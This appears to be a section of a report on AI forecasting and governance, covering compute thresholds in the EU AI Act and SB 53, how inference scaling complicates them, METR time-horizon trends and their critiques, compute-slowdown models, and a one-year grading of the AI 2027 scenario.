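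### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to identify the models that need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a since-rescinded US executive order. These thresholds spare the developers of most models the extra work, but they rely on models below the threshold being less capable than those above it.

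DeepSeek's R1 shows how this assumption can fail. Its training used about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, yet it scored slightly higher than o1 on the 2024 AIME contest. The same method could improve more worrying skills, although a mathematics score does not measure danger. Under Ord's rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 27 times its usual inference compute to match one trained at the EU threshold, or about 14 times according to the GPQA Diamond figures.

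Someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks can spend far more on computing per task than a company that serves millions of people. Adding inference to the threshold would not easily solve this, because the law would have to depend on how each person uses a model, and a regulator cannot know that at release.

In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of using thresholds. He was more cautious that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), writing only that it would "complicate" their use. He replaced his formula with a range, in which ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining, and noted that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He kept the example of 10²⁴ FLOP becoming equivalent to 10²⁷, though the new range would give a result between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ if the gains continued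 across all the added inference.

Ord also gave a reason to keep the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla's data supports this, since models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. A threshold can therefore still cover the most capable models while missing some that are capable enough to cause concern.

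Regulators have ways to reduce that gap. The EU's code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute, and Article 51 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model based on what it can do. SB 53 grants no equivalent power. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rules more complicated.

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP and prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would have been just over the post-training limit.

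### Extrapolating time horizons

Many forecasters now extrapolate time horizons, partly because benchmark scores stop at 100%. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that if a measure has an upper limit, models on a slowly growing compute budget eventually catch up on it with models on a fast-growing one. Suppose a low-compute model's failure rate falls from 10% to 1% while a high-compute model's falls from 1% to 0.01%. The gap in their scores shrinks from 9 points to about 1, but the low-compute model goes from failing 10 times as often as the high-compute one to failing 100 times as often. A time horizon has no upper limit, so the high-compute model's lead can keep growing on that measure.

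METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If that rate continued, models would reach a work month of 167 hours in about seven months and a work year of 2,000 hours in about 20. In January, Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year.

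In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One source of uncertainty is how long the tasks take people, since some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

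Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models reached about 30 minutes in late 2024. The faster growth since then has been on the harder part of the scale, so the acceleration is more impressive than it looks from the doubling times alone.

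The most serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from models' general capability scores with the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If performance on real work improved as fast as METR's measure, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lags the projections by about 18 months. The lag could be longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. A forecast for METR's tasks is therefore a poor guide to when a company could hand a whole job to a model.

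### If computing power grows more slowly

A plain extrapolation also assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tied the time horizon to the growth of computing used for research and training. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown in compute therefore hurts twice. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at steady rates, they derived a simple rule:

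future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means exponential growth. If compute had been growing tenfold every two years and slowed to tenfold every four years, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14 months.

To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family are trained with nearly the same methods. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They called the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

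They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the simple trend predicts. This delay is longer because models would reach the harder milestone later, after more years of slow compute growth. Both delays would be even longer if the gains from compute level off.

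Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experiments depend on compute and not on the number of researchers, so their forecast excludes the possibility that AI speeds up research enough to make up for scarce compute. When they added human researchers to the model, the result changed little, and halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. They did not model a large workforce of AI researchers.

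Progress has already outpaced the forecast's dates. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, a horizon of one work week in November 2026 would grow to one month by early 2028. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years to delay a one-month horizon until 2033. The recent acceleration is hard to explain by compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, which for a seven-month doubling time is about 3.3 times a year. By their rule, tenfold growth in the horizon would need roughly tenfold growth in compute. Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is growing only about 3.3 times a year, so better training methods probably account for much of the additional growth in horizons. A slowdown in compute could still slow progress, but from a higher starting point than the forecast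 assumed.

### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025, after developers had begun training models to reason. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and calculated a pace for each measure, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
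| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Central path of their forecasting model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time-horizon result looks worse against Lifland and Kokotajlo's original graph, which contained an error and showed a faster path. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that path. Later evidence is less favourable even to the corrected path, which had the 80% horizon reaching about three work weeks by the end of 2026. In November, the latest models METR tested were completing tasks of about one work week, and a model's horizon is shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

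Most of the compute predictions were on pace, but the size of training runs may be an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo believe that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they are very unsure because companies keep the figures secret. If they are right, time horizons grew about as fast as their model had predicted, even though the larger training runs in the scenario had not happened. A forecaster using the 2023 method would have expected progress to stall without those runs.

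The overall pace of about 65% depends on how the results are combined. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average the categories because they were more interested in what compute would achieve than in how much of it companies would have. They were also grading their own predictions, and one of the slowest measures, how much AI speeds up software research, fell behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

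They adjust the scenario's dates to match this pace. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers shifts it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.
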